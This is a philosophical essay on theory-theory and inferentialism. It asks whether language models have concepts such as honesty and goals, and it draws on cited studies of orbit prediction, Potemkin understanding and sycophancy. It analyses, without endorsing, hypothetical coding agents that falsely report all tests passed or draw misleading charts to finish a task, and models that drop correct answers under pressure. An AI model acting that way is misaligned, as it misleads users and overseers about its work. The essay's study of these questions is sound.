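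## If concepts belong to theories, what must a model be able to explain?

Prototype theory takes a concept's features and their weights as given. In 1985 the psychologists Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin argued that we can't sort things by similarity until something determines which features count. A lie and a recipe share any number of features, such as consisting of words and fitting on one page. We ignore these because we have some idea of why people lie. Murphy and Medin held that such explanatory knowledge, or theory, picks out the relevant features. In one of their examples, retold in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Theory-Theory of Concepts*, a man at a party jumps into a swimming pool with his clothes on. The other guests will probably decide that he is drunk because that would explain the jump, even though jumping into pools is hardly a typical feature of drunk people.

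According to theory-theory, a concept gets its identity from its place in a theory of this kind. A prototype of honesty lists "speaks plainly" and "corrects herself" as separate items, but a theory connects them. An honest speaker is trying to say what she believes, so when she discovers that she was wrong, she says so. A steady gaze has no such connection to her beliefs, so a con artist can fake it without becoming honest. Because an honest speaker's beliefs can be false, the theory also makes sense of the phrase "honest mistake", which was hard to explain with prototypes.

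A theory is more than a body of information. Alison Gopnik and Andrew Meltzoff proposed in 1997 that a theory explains evidence by appealing to things that are not part of that evidence, usually as causes. It also supports claims about what would have happened in other circumstances, makes predictions beyond the cases that prompted it, and changes when too much evidence goes against it. Everyday psychology meets these standards fairly well. We explain what people say by their beliefs and intentions, which we can't see, and we can work out what they would have said if they had believed something else. *Knowledge enrichment and conceptual change in folkbiology* (1998) calls such theories tacit, so a person can have one without being able to state it.

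### How children's concepts change

Much of the evidence comes from children. Susan Carey found in the 1980s that four-year-olds understand eating and breathing mainly as things that people do, and explain them by what people want. When she told them that people have an organ called a spleen, they inferred that dogs and bees have one too, but they rarely inferred that people have one after hearing that another animal does. By age ten, children no longer treated people as a special case. Carey concluded that a theory of biology gradually develops out of the child's theory of human behaviour, and that the concept LIVING THING develops with it.

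Gopnik and Meltzoff attributed theories even to infants. Until about twelve months, a baby who has seen a toy disappear under one cover and then under another will search under the first. They proposed that the baby hypothesizes that objects will be where they appeared before, and gives up this hypothesis when it keeps failing. That seems to credit the baby with a lot, and a habit of reaching to the same place might also explain the error.

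Frank Keil's experiments, published in 1989, bear more directly on what a concept is. In one series, he described an animal that looked and behaved like a horse but turned out to have a cow's insides, parents and babies. Five-year-olds said it was a horse. Seven-year-olds were more likely to say it was a cow, and adults were almost certain of it. In another series, he described a raccoon that doctors had dyed to look like a skunk and operated on so that it smelled like one. Five-year-olds thought it had become a skunk, but nine-year-olds were nearly sure it was still a raccoon. Even the youngest children did not judge by appearance alone, since they denied that any operation could turn an animal into a plant.

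Asplin (1998), in *Children's and adults' ability to generalize properties to novel objects*, estimated Keil's average scores from his graphs and repeated the experiment with 45 people, 15 in each age group. A score of 1 meant that the person thought the thing had become something else, 2 that they were undecided, and 3 that they thought it was still what it had been. The artefacts included a key that doctors melted down and made into a coin.

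| Study | Group | Animals and plants | Artefacts | Offspring of the altered animal or plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keil | about 5½ years | 1.75 | 1.4 | – |
| Keil | about 7½ years | 2.5 | 1.2 | – |
| Keil | nearly 10 years | 2.8 | 1.3 | – |
| Asplin | 7 years | 1.02 | 1.0 | 1.48 |
| Asplin | 10 years | 1.35 | 1.0 | 1.73 |
| Asplin | adults | 1.78 | 1.0 | 2.27 |

Both studies found that older people distinguish more sharply between natural kinds and artefacts. But Asplin's scores are far lower, and even Asplin's adults leaned towards saying that the raccoon was now a skunk. One likely reason is that Keil's interviewers challenged the children's answers and often told them what kind of babies the animal would have, whereas Asplin kept to a fixed script. Asplin's participants did better when asked what babies the animal would have. Eight of them said consistently that the animal had changed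 but would have babies of its original kind. If these people had a theory of animal kinds, their answers to "what is it now?" did not reveal it.

### Separating honesty from its signs

One can build similar cases for honesty by replacing the animal's insides and parentage with the speaker's belief and intention. In a discovery story, a financial adviser gives a client a prompt, plain and correct answer, but her emails later show that she thought it was wrong and hoped the client would lose money. In a transformation story, a witness sincerely describes what she saw. A lawyer then persuades her to add "as far as I recall" to every sentence, and she gives a wrong date because the calendar she checked has a misprint. Her statement now sounds evasive and contains a falsehood, but she still believes it and wants the court to know the truth. Someone who judges by surface signs will call the adviser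 honest and the witness dishonest.

Given Asplin's results, it would be unwise to ask a model only for the label. We can also ask what the speaker will do next, as with the question about babies. If the witness sees a correct calendar, she will probably correct the date. If the adviser learns that her answer was right after all, she has nothing to correct and may be disappointed. We can also ask what each would have said if she had believed something different. The witness would have made a different statement, because her words depend on what she believes, while the adviser's depend on what she wants the client to believe. A model that gets these answers right in unfamiliar stories is using belief and intention to explain speech, much as a person would.

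People's reasons can also show that they share a concept even when their verdicts differ. The Indonesian respondent who said that the nurse had pretended to know the answer disagreed with most Americans, but explained the verdict by citing what the nurse knew and was trying to do. On theory-theory, that is a reason to think the respondent shares the Americans' concept, even if the scores differ.

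### Predicting without a theory

A language model could do well on stories like these without a theory, by relying on patterns in the many stories it has read. The astronomer Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' positions very accurately by treating their orbits as ellipses, but Newton's mechanics explained the orbits and applied to other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a neural network that learned to predict orbits would also learn Newton's mechanics. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on positions from ten million simulated solar systems, and it predicted orbits in new solar systems almost perfectly.

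They went on to train the network briefly on a related task, predicting the strength of the force between a planet and its sun, and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its answers. According to Newton, the force depends on the two masses and the distance between them:

F ∝ m₁m₂/r²

For one sample of solar systems, the program found that the network's answers fitted F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. Four other samples yielded four other formulas, none of them Newton's. The task was feasible, because the program recovered Newton's law every time from the answers of a simple system that used the true masses and positions.

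An experiment with the board game Othello suggests that such networks instead learn the distinctions they need for prediction. Networks trained on records of games almost always proposed legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained one of them further to reconstruct the board, it often produced a board with pieces in the wrong places but exactly the same legal moves. Predicting moves had never required it to tell such boards apart. The same could happen with honesty in post-training. If human raters reward a sincere answer and a flattering one equally, training on their ratings doesn't teach a model to distinguish the two, although it may have learned the difference in pretraining.

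The Othello networks had learned something about the board, however. A transformer that had already learned to predict moves was trained further to identify which colour had more pieces. It was right 96 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for one trained on that task from scratch. So a network may learn more than surface patterns without having a full theory.

Vafa and colleagues also tested three large language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, without being told that these numbers were forces, and had to predict the force at the others. The masses in any one system stay the same, so the force depends only on distance, which makes the task easier. Most of the predictions were still poor, even though all three models had trained on text that explains Newton's law. The experiment covered only five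 solar systems, and stronger models have since replaced these three. But it shows that a model can train on many explanations of a theory and still fail to use it when the question doesn't mention it. A good essay on why honesty depends on belief would therefore be weak evidence that the model uses this idea when it judges a speaker or writes an answer.

Some evidence points the other way. Millière and Buckner cite a 2025 experiment by Ahuja and colleagues, who trained language models only on sentences in which the subject is next to its verb. The models still made verbs agree with their subjects in new sentences where many words separated the two. They had learned something about sentence structure beyond the patterns in their training data. Vafa and colleagues themselves cite work in which language models inferred facts that were only implicit in scattered training documents and used them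 in other tasks.

Findings about grammar and gravity may not carry over to psychology, and there is some reason to expect models to do better with psychology than with gravity. The orbit data contained no descriptions of forces, but people constantly write about what others believed, wanted and were trying to hide, and it is hard to predict the next line of a novel without keeping track of this.

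The inductive bias probe used by Vafa and colleagues could be adapted to test whether a model thinks about speakers in terms of beliefs and intentions. Unlike the probes that read activations, it tests how a system generalises from a few examples. One would make up a word, say "blick", and apply it to speakers according to a rule based only on their beliefs and intentions. One would then show the model a few labelled stories, ask it to label new ones, and repeat the procedure with many different rules. If the model thinks about speakers in these terms, it should give the same label to two stories with the same belief and intention, however different they look. It should often give different labels to stories that differ in belief or intention, even if the words spoken are identical. Both results matter, because a model that called every speaker blick would pass the first test.

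### Extending a concept to new situations

A theory matters most in cases unlike the familiar examples. Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but is not writing on its behalf, argues in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* that AI systems will often have to apply concepts such as "honest" and "harmless" to decisions unlike any that people have faced, sometimes without being able to ask people for guidance. Carlsmith is most worried about manipulation. Suppose a very capable system can predict how someone will respond to each of a thousand truthful wordings of a question. It then has to choose a wording knowing what answer it will get. Asking the person which wording would be fair doesn't solve the problem, because the system can predict that answer too.

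Carlsmith distinguishes the capability to extend a concept as people would after careful thought from the disposition to do so. Advanced systems will probably acquire the capability anyway, so the disposition is the greater concern. A system might correctly predict how people would extend "honest" to a new case and still act on some other standard.

Carlsmith does not think the match has to be exact. A system might be guided by "schmonesty", a concept that mostly overlaps with honesty, and still be honest in every case that matters. This is more likely if the system treats schmonesty as a limit on its conduct rather than something to maximise, since maximising tends to lead to strange borderline cases. However, manipulation by a highly capable system could consist largely of borderline cases, where a small difference between its concept and ours could matter a great deal.

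Theory-theory explains how two concepts could agree on familiar cases and differ on new ones, but it does not guarantee that there is always a correct way to apply a concept to a new case. Our theory of honesty assumes that a speaker has fairly stable beliefs. If a chatbot asserts something in one conversation and denies it in the next, it may be unclear what it believes, and therefore what being honest would require of it. Carlsmith suspects that when our picture of the world changes, there may be no fact about whether an old concept still applies. The answer may depend partly on whether people are inclined to keep using the concept.

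### GOAL as a theoretical term

We get the concept GOAL from the same theory that explains honest speech by belief and intention. Theory-theory gets its name from Adam Morton, who proposed in 1980 that everyday psychology is a kind of theory. David Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, had already shown how such a theory could define its own terms. He imagines a detective who tells the guests at a country house that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body, that Y set a time bomb in the attic, that X later met Z in the billiard room, and so on. Nobody has heard of X, Y and Z before, but the story gives each of them a role. If the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, and of no other three people, then they are X, Y and Z.

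If we replace the names with variables and say "there are three people such that …", we get the story's Ramsey sentence, named after Frank Ramsey. Lewis proposed doing the same for psychology by collecting all the platitudes about how mental states relate to evidence, behaviour and one another, and replacing the mental terms with variables. A toy version with three platitudes might run as follows.

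1. If there is strong evidence that p, S usually comes to believe that p.
2. If S wants q, and believes that doing A would bring q about, S usually does A.
3. If S wants q, and believes that doing A would prevent q, S usually avoids doing A.

Put B for believing and D for wanting, and call the resulting description T[B, D]. The theory then claims that exactly one pair of states fits the description, and defines belief and desire as that pair:

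(belief, desire) = the one pair (B, D) such that T[B, D]

A thermostat does not fit the description. Its reading responds to the temperature somewhat as a belief responds to evidence, and its setting resembles a desire. But nothing in it represents that turning on the heating would warm the room, so it has no state that could serve as the belief in the second and third sentences. It has a minimal goal but no desire, even by the standards of this small theory.

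Suppose a coding agent, a language model that can run programs, has to test some software and report the results. Researchers find two states inside it, X and Y. When they edit the test log to record a failure, X changes to match, as the first sentence requires. As long as Y is present, the agent reports failures, and it avoids writing that all tests passed when X indicates that this would mislead the user. When the researchers suppress Y, X still indicates the failure, but the agent writes whatever finishes the job soonest. X then fills the role of belief and Y the role of desire, and the agent seems to want to report honestly. The researchers infer this desire, which nobody has observed, because it explains what the agent does, just as the guests at the party inferred that the man was drunk.

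There may be rival explanations, such as that Y is a desire for the user's approval and the agent believes that the user will read the log. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that this kind of uncertainty is worse for language models than for animals, whose drives we can usually guess. We are often unsure of both a model's goals and its beliefs. Agents are easier to study than chatbots, because a chatbot that contradicts itself may have taken no action that would show which statement it believes.

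The first platitude helps a little. If the agent gets strong evidence that nobody will read the log, it should believe this, and a desire for approval alone would give it no reason to report the failure. If it still reports the failure, one could say that it suspects a trap, but each added assumption makes the approval hypothesis less convincing. If two pairs of states fit the platitudes equally well, Lewis would say that "belief" and "desire" name nothing in the agent, and it would not be true that the agent wants to be honest.

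The full list of platitudes is much longer than three, and includes some about pleasure and disappointment that a model may not satisfy. Lewis allows for an imperfect fit. If the detective says that Y went to the attic at 11:17 when it was really 11:37, the story is strictly true of nobody, but X, Y and Z are still the people who come closest to fitting it, provided they come close enough. "Close enough" is as vague here as the threshold for a prototype. But the platitudes are more demanding than a prototype in one way, because they constrain one another. For example, nothing counts as a desire unless it works together with something that counts as a belief.

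It also matters whose theory we use. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) applies Lewis's method to language agents, systems that keep their goals and plans as written text and use a language model to act on them. The agents' designers intended these texts to work the way beliefs and desires do according to the platitudes, so the method implies fairly directly that such systems can have both. A line in a file, such as "be honest with the user", might then fill the desire role, and another agent built on the same model might have no such desire. Psychofunctionalism would give a different test because it takes the roles from an empirical theory of human cognition, and a language model might not fit that theory at all.

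Keil's results suggest why people disagree about this. We think of a key in terms of what it does, so a key melted down and made into a coin is now a coin. We think of a raccoon as having a hidden nature that paint and surgery don't change. People who think of desires as they think of keys will be satisfied if something in the model does what a desire does, while people who think of desires as they think of raccoons will suspect that the model has only been made to look as though it wants things. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) holds that if ordinary people readily apply "belief" and "desire" to language models, a theory of what these states are should try to respect that, and needs a reason to depart from it. That seems fair as a starting point, but people can readily apply a word and be wrong, as five-year-olds were when they called the altered raccoon a skunk.

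### Poor theories and changed theories

People can have a concept without much of a theory. Someone who has read about the Higgs boson in a newspaper can wonder whether physicists have found it yet without knowing any particle physics. Someone can have the concept of billiards and know only that it is a British game like pool. If theory-theory denies that these people have the concepts, it is surely too strict.

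Carey replies that not every concept needs a theory of its own. Educated adults who are not scientists have perhaps a dozen large theories, about subjects such as psychology, biology and economics, and their other concepts belong to these. HONESTY belongs to psychology, and it is hard to imagine someone having the concept without knowing that people say things because of what they believe and want. So the objection is weaker for honesty than for the Higgs boson. Another reply is that even a sketchy grasp of causes counts as a theory, since most people's understanding of most things is sketchy. By the same standard, a model should not have to give an account of honesty that most people who are honest could not give.

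Even this lenient standard is stricter than prototype theory's. A model could sort all of Coleman and Kay's stories as Californians do and still fail to meet it, if the model could not explain why the nurse would correct herself and the man who ate the cake would not.

The other objection is that if a concept gets its identity from a theory, a new theory seems to bring new concepts with it. Physicists once held that atoms were the smallest, indivisible pieces of matter. If that belief was part of their concept ATOM, they could not later have discovered that atoms have parts. They could only have started to think about something else. The difficulty comes from meaning holism, the view that what a concept means depends on much of what the thinker believes.

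For a language model, the problem arises with retraining. Suppose a model thinks an answer is honest as long as every sentence in it is true, and its developers train it to count misleading truths as dishonest. If the old view was part of the model's concept, the model had a correct view of something else, such as literal truthfulness, rather than a mistaken view of honesty. The developers have then given it a new concept, although they will say they corrected its view of honesty. They may also have replaced one value with another, or they may have left the old value in place and only taught the model a new use for the word "honest". In the second case, the model will talk about honesty as we do but still care only about literal truth.

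Gopnik and Meltzoff accept that concepts change in this way, and think young children may be somewhat incomprehensible to adults. Carey prefers to say that a concept's role in a theory can change while what it refers to stays the same. A third option is that concepts occur in theories but do not get their identity from them. This avoids the problem by giving up theory-theory as defined here.

Lewis's detective suggests how to make Carey's reply more precise. When the detective corrects 11:17 to 11:37, he is still talking about the same murderers, because the same three people come closest to fitting both versions. Likewise, if honesty already fitted the model's old theory best, even though that theory overlooked misleading truths, retraining has corrected a mistake about honesty. If literal truthfulness fitted the old theory better, retraining has changed what the model's concept refers to.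 To tell these cases apart, we would have to look at what else the model thought before retraining, such as whether it already held that honest people try not to leave others with false beliefs.

The model's answers about misleading truths won't show whether its values changed as well as its theory, because the developers trained those answers. A better test would use a kind of deception that the retraining did not cover, such as plotting true figures on a chart whose scale hides a loss. If the model calls the chart dishonest but draws it anyway whenever that suits its task, the retraining has probably changed its concept but not its values.

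## If having a concept means answering for inferences, does a model qualify?

If a colleague called a chart dishonest and then drew it anyway, we would ask her to explain herself. She took on a responsibility when she used the word, and drawing the chart violates it. According to inferentialism, to have the concept HONESTY is to be answerable in this way for how one uses it.

The view begins with the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, who explained the meaning of a word by its use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars* describes three kinds of move a speaker can make. In a language-entry move, she responds in words to what she perceives, for example by saying "That's red" when she sees a tomato. In a move within language, she infers one claim from another or replies to what someone has said. In a language-exit move, she says she will do something and then does it.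 A party guest who hears a man deny eating the cake she saw him eat might make all three. She remarks that he is lying, infers that he knows where the cake went, and says she will tell the host, which she then does.

Sellars especially emphasized the moves within language, many of which don't depend on formal logic. We go from "It is raining" to "The street will be wet", or from "She lied to him" to "She did not believe what she told him", without an extra premise connecting the two. Sellars called such steps *material inferences* and held that the material inferences involving a word together determine its core meaning.

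### The parrot that says "red"

In *Semantic Inferentialism and Logical Expressivism*, Brandom imagines a parrot trained to say "That's red" whenever it sees something red. He denies that the parrot has the concept RED, because it does not treat "That's red" as ruling out "That's green", following from "That's scarlet" or implying "That's coloured". The parrot may sort things by colour as reliably as a person does, but a piece of iron also sorts its surroundings, by rusting in some and not in others. Brandom also concludes that nobody can have just one concept, since having RED involves knowing some of its connections to other concepts.

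Sorting is therefore weaker evidence of having a concept than prototype theory implies. A probe that reads a model's activations and outputs "dishonest" could be right every time without having the concept HONESTY, because it makes no other use of the word. Language models have a stronger claim to having concepts than the parrot does, because they can correctly answer whether a scarlet ball is coloured and whether it could also be green all over. But Brandom holds that the connections between concepts are norms, and that a speaker must be subject to them as well as reproduce them.

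### Keeping score

Brandom's *Objectivity and the Normative Fine Structure of Rationality* describes assertion as a move in what Sellars called the game of giving and asking for reasons. By making a claim, a speaker takes on a *commitment*. If she says that a swatch of cloth is red, she ought also to accept that it is coloured. Her *entitlement* is her right to make the claim, which she can show by giving reasons, such as that she looked at the cloth in daylight. Two claims are *incompatible* if commitment to one rules out entitlement to the other, as with "The swatch is red" and "The swatch is green". Speakers keep *score* by tracking one another's commitments and entitlements.

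Incompatibility also gives one account of what follows from what. Write I(p) for the set of all claims incompatible with p. Then:

p entails q if everything in I(q) is also in I(p)

"The swatch is vermilion" entails "The swatch is red" because whatever rules out red also rules out vermilion. The reverse does not hold, since "The swatch is scarlet" rules out vermilion but not red.

These sets can differ even for claims that people usually make together. A speaker who is ready to say that the swatch is red will also be ready to say that she is in a position to claim that it is. But "Rational beings never evolved" is incompatible only with the second claim, because cloth could be red with nobody there to say so. Similarly, the honest answers may be the same ones that raters approve throughout a model's training, but "No rater ever saw this answer" implies only that raters didn't approve the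 answer, not that it is dishonest. A speaker who draws this distinction does not use "honest" to mean "approved".

The inferences a speaker is committed to can differ from the ones she is disposed to draw. An engineer who reports that every test passed and adds that test seven failed has contradicted herself, even if she would never notice. Conceptual role semantics, a causal relative of inferentialism, is concerned with the inferences she actually tends to draw. Brandom objects that explaining norms by such tendencies leaves no room for a difference between what people do and what they ought to do. Someone who regularly inferred "He lied" from "He was wrong" would then just have an unusual concept. On Brandom's view she is making a mistake, because using the word "lied" makes her answerable to standards she shares with other speakers.

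Laurier (2009), in *Making "Reasons" Explicit*, doubts that Brandom's notion of commitment is normative and rejects his comparison of commitment and entitlement with obligation and permission. If Laurier is right, inferentialism may be closer to the causal accounts than it looks.

### What "I value honesty" commits a speaker to

A person who says she values honesty is committed to some further claims, such as that dishonesty counts against a plan. She is also committed to admitting mistakes that other people have relied on, and to not using true statements to mislead, even when misleading someone would be convenient. She can't consistently add that she would deceive anyone whenever it benefited her, though she can admit that she lied yesterday, because people sometimes fail to do what they are committed to. But if she lied every day and never minded, her listeners would stop accepting that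 she values honesty.

Her entitlement comes mostly from her record, especially from occasions when she lost something by being honest. A model that writes "I value honesty" isn't entitled to the claim just because it learned to write this in training, since developers could train a dishonest model to write it too. Tests of its conduct would be better grounds. Brandom also leaves room for the view that a reliable speaker can be entitled to a claim without having good reason to think that she is. A model whose reports about itself regularly proved correct might then be entitled to this one, even if it couldn't say why.

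The table shows how a user might keep score on a coding agent that has to test some software.

| Event | What the agent is committed to | Is it entitled? |
|---|---|---|
| It writes that it values honesty | Not misleading the user, and correcting any false impression it creates | Provisionally, depending on its record |
| It reports that all the tests passed | No test having failed | Yes, if it ran the tests and read the log |
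| The user finds a failure in the log and asks about it | The same, until it withdraws the report | No, unless it can explain the failure away |
| It replies that it saw the failure but thought the user wanted good news | Having misled the user | Yes, but its claim to value honesty is now in doubt |
| It corrects the report and points out another omission | The corrected report | Yes, and its claim to value honesty regains some support |

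A con artist who tells his victims that he values honesty commits himself to it, and they can hold him to it once they find him out. He has the concept and the commitment, but honesty is not one of his goals. Brandom distinguishes attributing a commitment to someone else from acknowledging one's own. His victims attribute the commitment to him, but he acknowledges it only in words. To have honesty as a conceptual goal, he would have to acknowledge it in practice by letting it affect what he says.

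On Brandom's account, attributing a goal to someone also means holding them to it. An engineer who says that a thermostat wants the room at 20 degrees is predicting what it will do, and if the room stays cold she will repair it. But if she says that a colleague wants to be honest, she treats the colleague as committed to honesty, and a lie would give her grounds for complaint. To say in this sense that a model values honesty is to treat it as a participant from whom one can demand reasons. Interpretationism also treats attribution as a stance, but requires only that it explain behaviour well. Brandom's account also requires that it be appropriate to hold the system to what we attribute to it. The attributor takes on a commitment too, so a company that advertises its model as honest owes its customers grounds for saying so.

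### Can feedback make a model answerable?

Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, argue that Brandom's theory suits language models well. Developers don't program a model with rules of logic. It picks up from text that apples are fruit, and then draws this material inference directly. Arai and Tsugawa also find a source of norms in post-training. In the method they describe, human raters compare two answers to the same prompt x, and developers train a separate *reward model* to predict which one they prefer. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and its training reduces the average over all pairs of

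loss = −ln σ(r(x, preferred answer) − r(x, other answer))

where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the preferred answer scores 2 points higher than the other, the loss is about 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is about 2.13. The language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Arai and Tsugawa interpret negative feedback as a sanction, which marks an answer as one that the model ought not to have given.

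However, the formula uses only which answer the raters preferred, not their reasons, and the model has no chance to defend the rejected answer. This makes the process more like training the parrot than challenging a speaker.

Sellars thought that human speakers start out in a similar way. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars* explains that some rules specify how things ought to be, and the things they apply to need not understand them. Clock chimes ought to strike on the quarter hour, but only people can follow that rule. Similarly, trainers who know the rules of a language can reward a learner until her speech conforms to them, before she has any concepts, including that of a rule. Training by reward therefore doesn't disqualify a model, but the model must do more than conform to the rules to qualify, since a beginner without concepts can conform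 too.

A harder problem is what makes an answer correct. Arai and Tsugawa hold that human feedback determines whether a model's sentences are correct, so if raters consistently preferred a flattering falsehood, the model would be correct to assert it. They accept that people can easily distort what a model takes to be true, for instance by changing every "Apples are red" in its training data to "Apples are rainbow-colored". But Brandom used the swatch to argue that a claim about colour is not a claim about anyone's attitudes or entitlements. An inferentialist should say that feedback can teach a model to be honest but cannot determine what honesty is. Arai and Tsugawa leave open whether models reason with concepts in Brandom's sense, and they see a mismatch between his theory, which deals in separate propositions, and models, which compute with continuous quantities.

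Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, finds five positions in the debate. One is that models have only syntax. The other four credit models with *inferential semantics*, a grasp of how pieces of text relate to one another, but differ on whether the models' words also refer to things in the world. Some philosophers deny this. Others accept it because a model's internal structure resembles the world's, because models belong to the same chains of communication as human speakers, or, for chatbots only, because of human feedback. Søgaard proposes a sixth position, that both base models and chatbots have reference through internal structure and outside connections together.

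This broad agreement about inferential semantics supports Brandom's view less than it might seem to. Søgaard equates having inferential semantics with having a world model, which lets a system work out, for example, that buying a car means buying a vehicle. Even WordNet, a database of relations between English words, can count as a world model, although nobody can ask it to justify a claim or hold it to one.

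One of Søgaard's arguments also bears on accountability. Suppose developers train one of two identical models on human feedback, but the training changes nothing because the model was already as good as it could be. If feedback were needed for reference, only that model's words would refer to anything, which Søgaard finds absurd. An inferentialist who ties concepts to social standing faces a similar case, but can reply that identical things often differ in standing. For example, one of two identical signatures can be binding and the other not, depending on who wrote them. The models would then differ in how people treat them, and training that changed nothing would not be enough to create that difference.

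### Defining a concept and misapplying it

Someone who can define a haiku can usually recognise one. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, tested whether the same is true of language models. They point out that people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of regular ways. For example, someone who thinks that a haiku's lines have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so an examiner needs only a few questions to detect the mistake. If models can misunderstand concepts in ways that people don't, they might answer those questions correctly and still misunderstand the concept.

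Researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2 per cent of the definitions were correct. They then tested how well the models used the concepts they had defined correctly. The models misclassified a little over a quarter of the examples, compared with the half expected from guessing. The failure rate was 40 per cent both for producing examples and for editing them. In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote a line that did not fit it, and then recognised that the line did not rhyme.

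For an inferentialist, giving a correct definition commits the speaker to applying it in every case it covers, and these models did not meet that commitment. This does not prove they lacked the concepts, since people also fall short of their commitments. But like the experiment with Newton's law, it shows that models can explain an idea well and still fail to use it.

Mancoridis and colleagues also checked whether models' answers contradicted each other. A model had to generate an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate query, classify it as one or the other. The answers conflicted in about 32 per cent of cases for GPT-4o and about 30 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The rate was 2 per cent or less for two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, so this result was already largely out of date for newer models when the study appeared. Reasoning helped less with applying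 concepts, and DeepSeek-R1 failed 52 per cent of the editing tasks.

In another test, models wrote questions related to one they had answered correctly, answered them, and graded the answers. Their grades differed from the expected grades about 31 per cent of the time, though a badly written question could also cause a mismatch. o3-mini did slightly worse than average. Later models have replaced all of these, so the failure rates don't show how often current models fail.

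The researchers also cite a 2023 experiment by Berglund and colleagues in which models trained on statements of the form "A is B" failed to learn "B is A". This is a failure of material inference, similar to accepting that Pittsburgh is west of Princeton but being unable to say whether Princeton is east of Pittsburgh.

### Giving way without a reason

A speaker's response to a challenge also shows whether she treats herself as answerable for her claims. If someone asks "Are you sure?" without giving a reason for doubt, she may recheck her claim, but she shouldn't drop it if she finds nothing wrong. Earlier language models often reversed their answers when asked this. According to *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), Laban and colleagues found in 2024 that models did so about 46 per cent of the time.

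Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, shows that the effect of such a challenge depends on how much a model can write before it answers again. Lee gave small open models multiple-choice questions, told them "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and recorded their final answers. Let a be the share of first answers that were right, k the share of those right answers that the model then abandoned, and c the share of wrong answers that it corrected. The change in accuracy is:

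Δ = (1 − a)c − ak

Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters, got 66 per cent of the questions right at first. When it could write up to 1,024 tokens, it abandoned 13.6 per cent of its right answers and corrected 43.2 per cent of its wrong ones:

Δ = 0.34 × 0.432 − 0.66 × 0.136 ≈ 0.057

The challenge raised the model's accuracy by 5.7 percentage points. With a limit of 96 tokens, the model corrected only 12.3 per cent of its wrong answers, and its accuracy fell slightly.

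Lee also trained probes to predict which wrong answers a model would correct. When the model gave short replies, these probes also helped predict which right answers it would abandon, as if both changes came from a single tendency to give way. When it gave full replies, the probes no longer helped predict which right answers it would abandon. This suggests that a model with room to reason responds more to the question itself and less to being challenged, which is closer to what Brandom's game requires.

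Even with full replies, though, Qwen3-4B abandoned 11.3 per cent of the right answers in which it had been at least 90 per cent confident. Another model, OLMo-2 7B, kept most of its right answers but began 80 per cent of its replies with a concession such as "You're right", so someone keeping score would not know whether it had withdrawn its claim. Simply making models stick to their answers would not help either. In a version of the test without reasoning, Lee altered Qwen3-4B's activations so that it never abandoned a right answer, but it also stopped correcting nearly all of its wrong ones.

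It is unclear how far Lee's more encouraging result extends. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that empty challenges make models abandon right answers but do not lead them to correct wrong ones. Sycophancy, which covers more than abandoning answers, also persists in much stronger models. *FIGS* (2026) finds that eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, are often sycophantic under an ordinary system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. An instruction to prioritise accuracy reduced sycophancy in all eight but also made most of them colder towards users. The older 46 per cent figure should not be applied to current models, although the weakness behind it has not disappeared.

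An inferentialist would also want to know why a model changes its answer. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) describes rebuttals that range from a bare denial to an invented citation, and counts abandoned right answers separately from accepted corrections. A model that gives way to a fake citation is mistaken, but it has responded to something that would be a reason if it were genuine. If it gives way just as readily to a bare denial, it is not distinguishing reasons from insistence. How a model stands firm matters too, and *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* points out that tests recording only whether a model changes its answer do not distinguish one that apologises while keeping its answer from one that argues back.

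### Who answers for what a model says?

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that no test of this kind could show that a model has commitments. To have commitments, a speaker must be in a position where others can challenge and sanction her, and where she bears the consequences when they withdraw her entitlements. On this account, people do all the scorekeeping when they use a model. Even the conventions that models develop among themselves become norms only if people take them up. Because having commitments depends on the speaker's position and not on capability, a more capable model is no closer to having them.

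A model that misleads a user loses nothing comparable to a job or a friendship. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) describes how readers draw further conclusions from claims that go beyond the evidence, although nobody will ever hold the speaker accountable for the results. One reply is that a sanction need not hurt. If users discover that a model's summaries are unreliable and stop relying on them, the model has lost entitlement, which is a basic penalty in Brandom's game. A company can lose its reputation this way without feeling anything. But a company also has money to pay damages and managers who want to protect its name. A model has neither, and if anybody pays for its false statements, it will be the people who built or used it.

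Some chatbots also start each conversation with no record of the last. That does not by itself free them from commitments, since a person who forgets a promise is still bound by it as long as someone else remembers. A user can show a model a claim it made yesterday and ask it to defend or withdraw it, and an agent that keeps written files can look up its earlier statements. Whether the model then has to answer for what it said depends partly on whether the commitment belongs to the model, to the conversation or to the character the model presents.

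Another reply is based on how children become answerable. Parents ask a small child why she hit her brother long before she can give a good answer, and she learns to give reasons partly because they keep asking. If people can treat a child as answerable before she fully is, they might do the same with a model. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems the required kind of position.

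However, people could not do this with just anything. Asking a parrot to justify its words is pointless because the request does not affect what it says next. So behavioural tests still matter, even if Fenoglio is right that they cannot establish standing on their own. Whether a model qualifies depends on whether a community may treat it as answerable and whether its behaviour supports that treatment.

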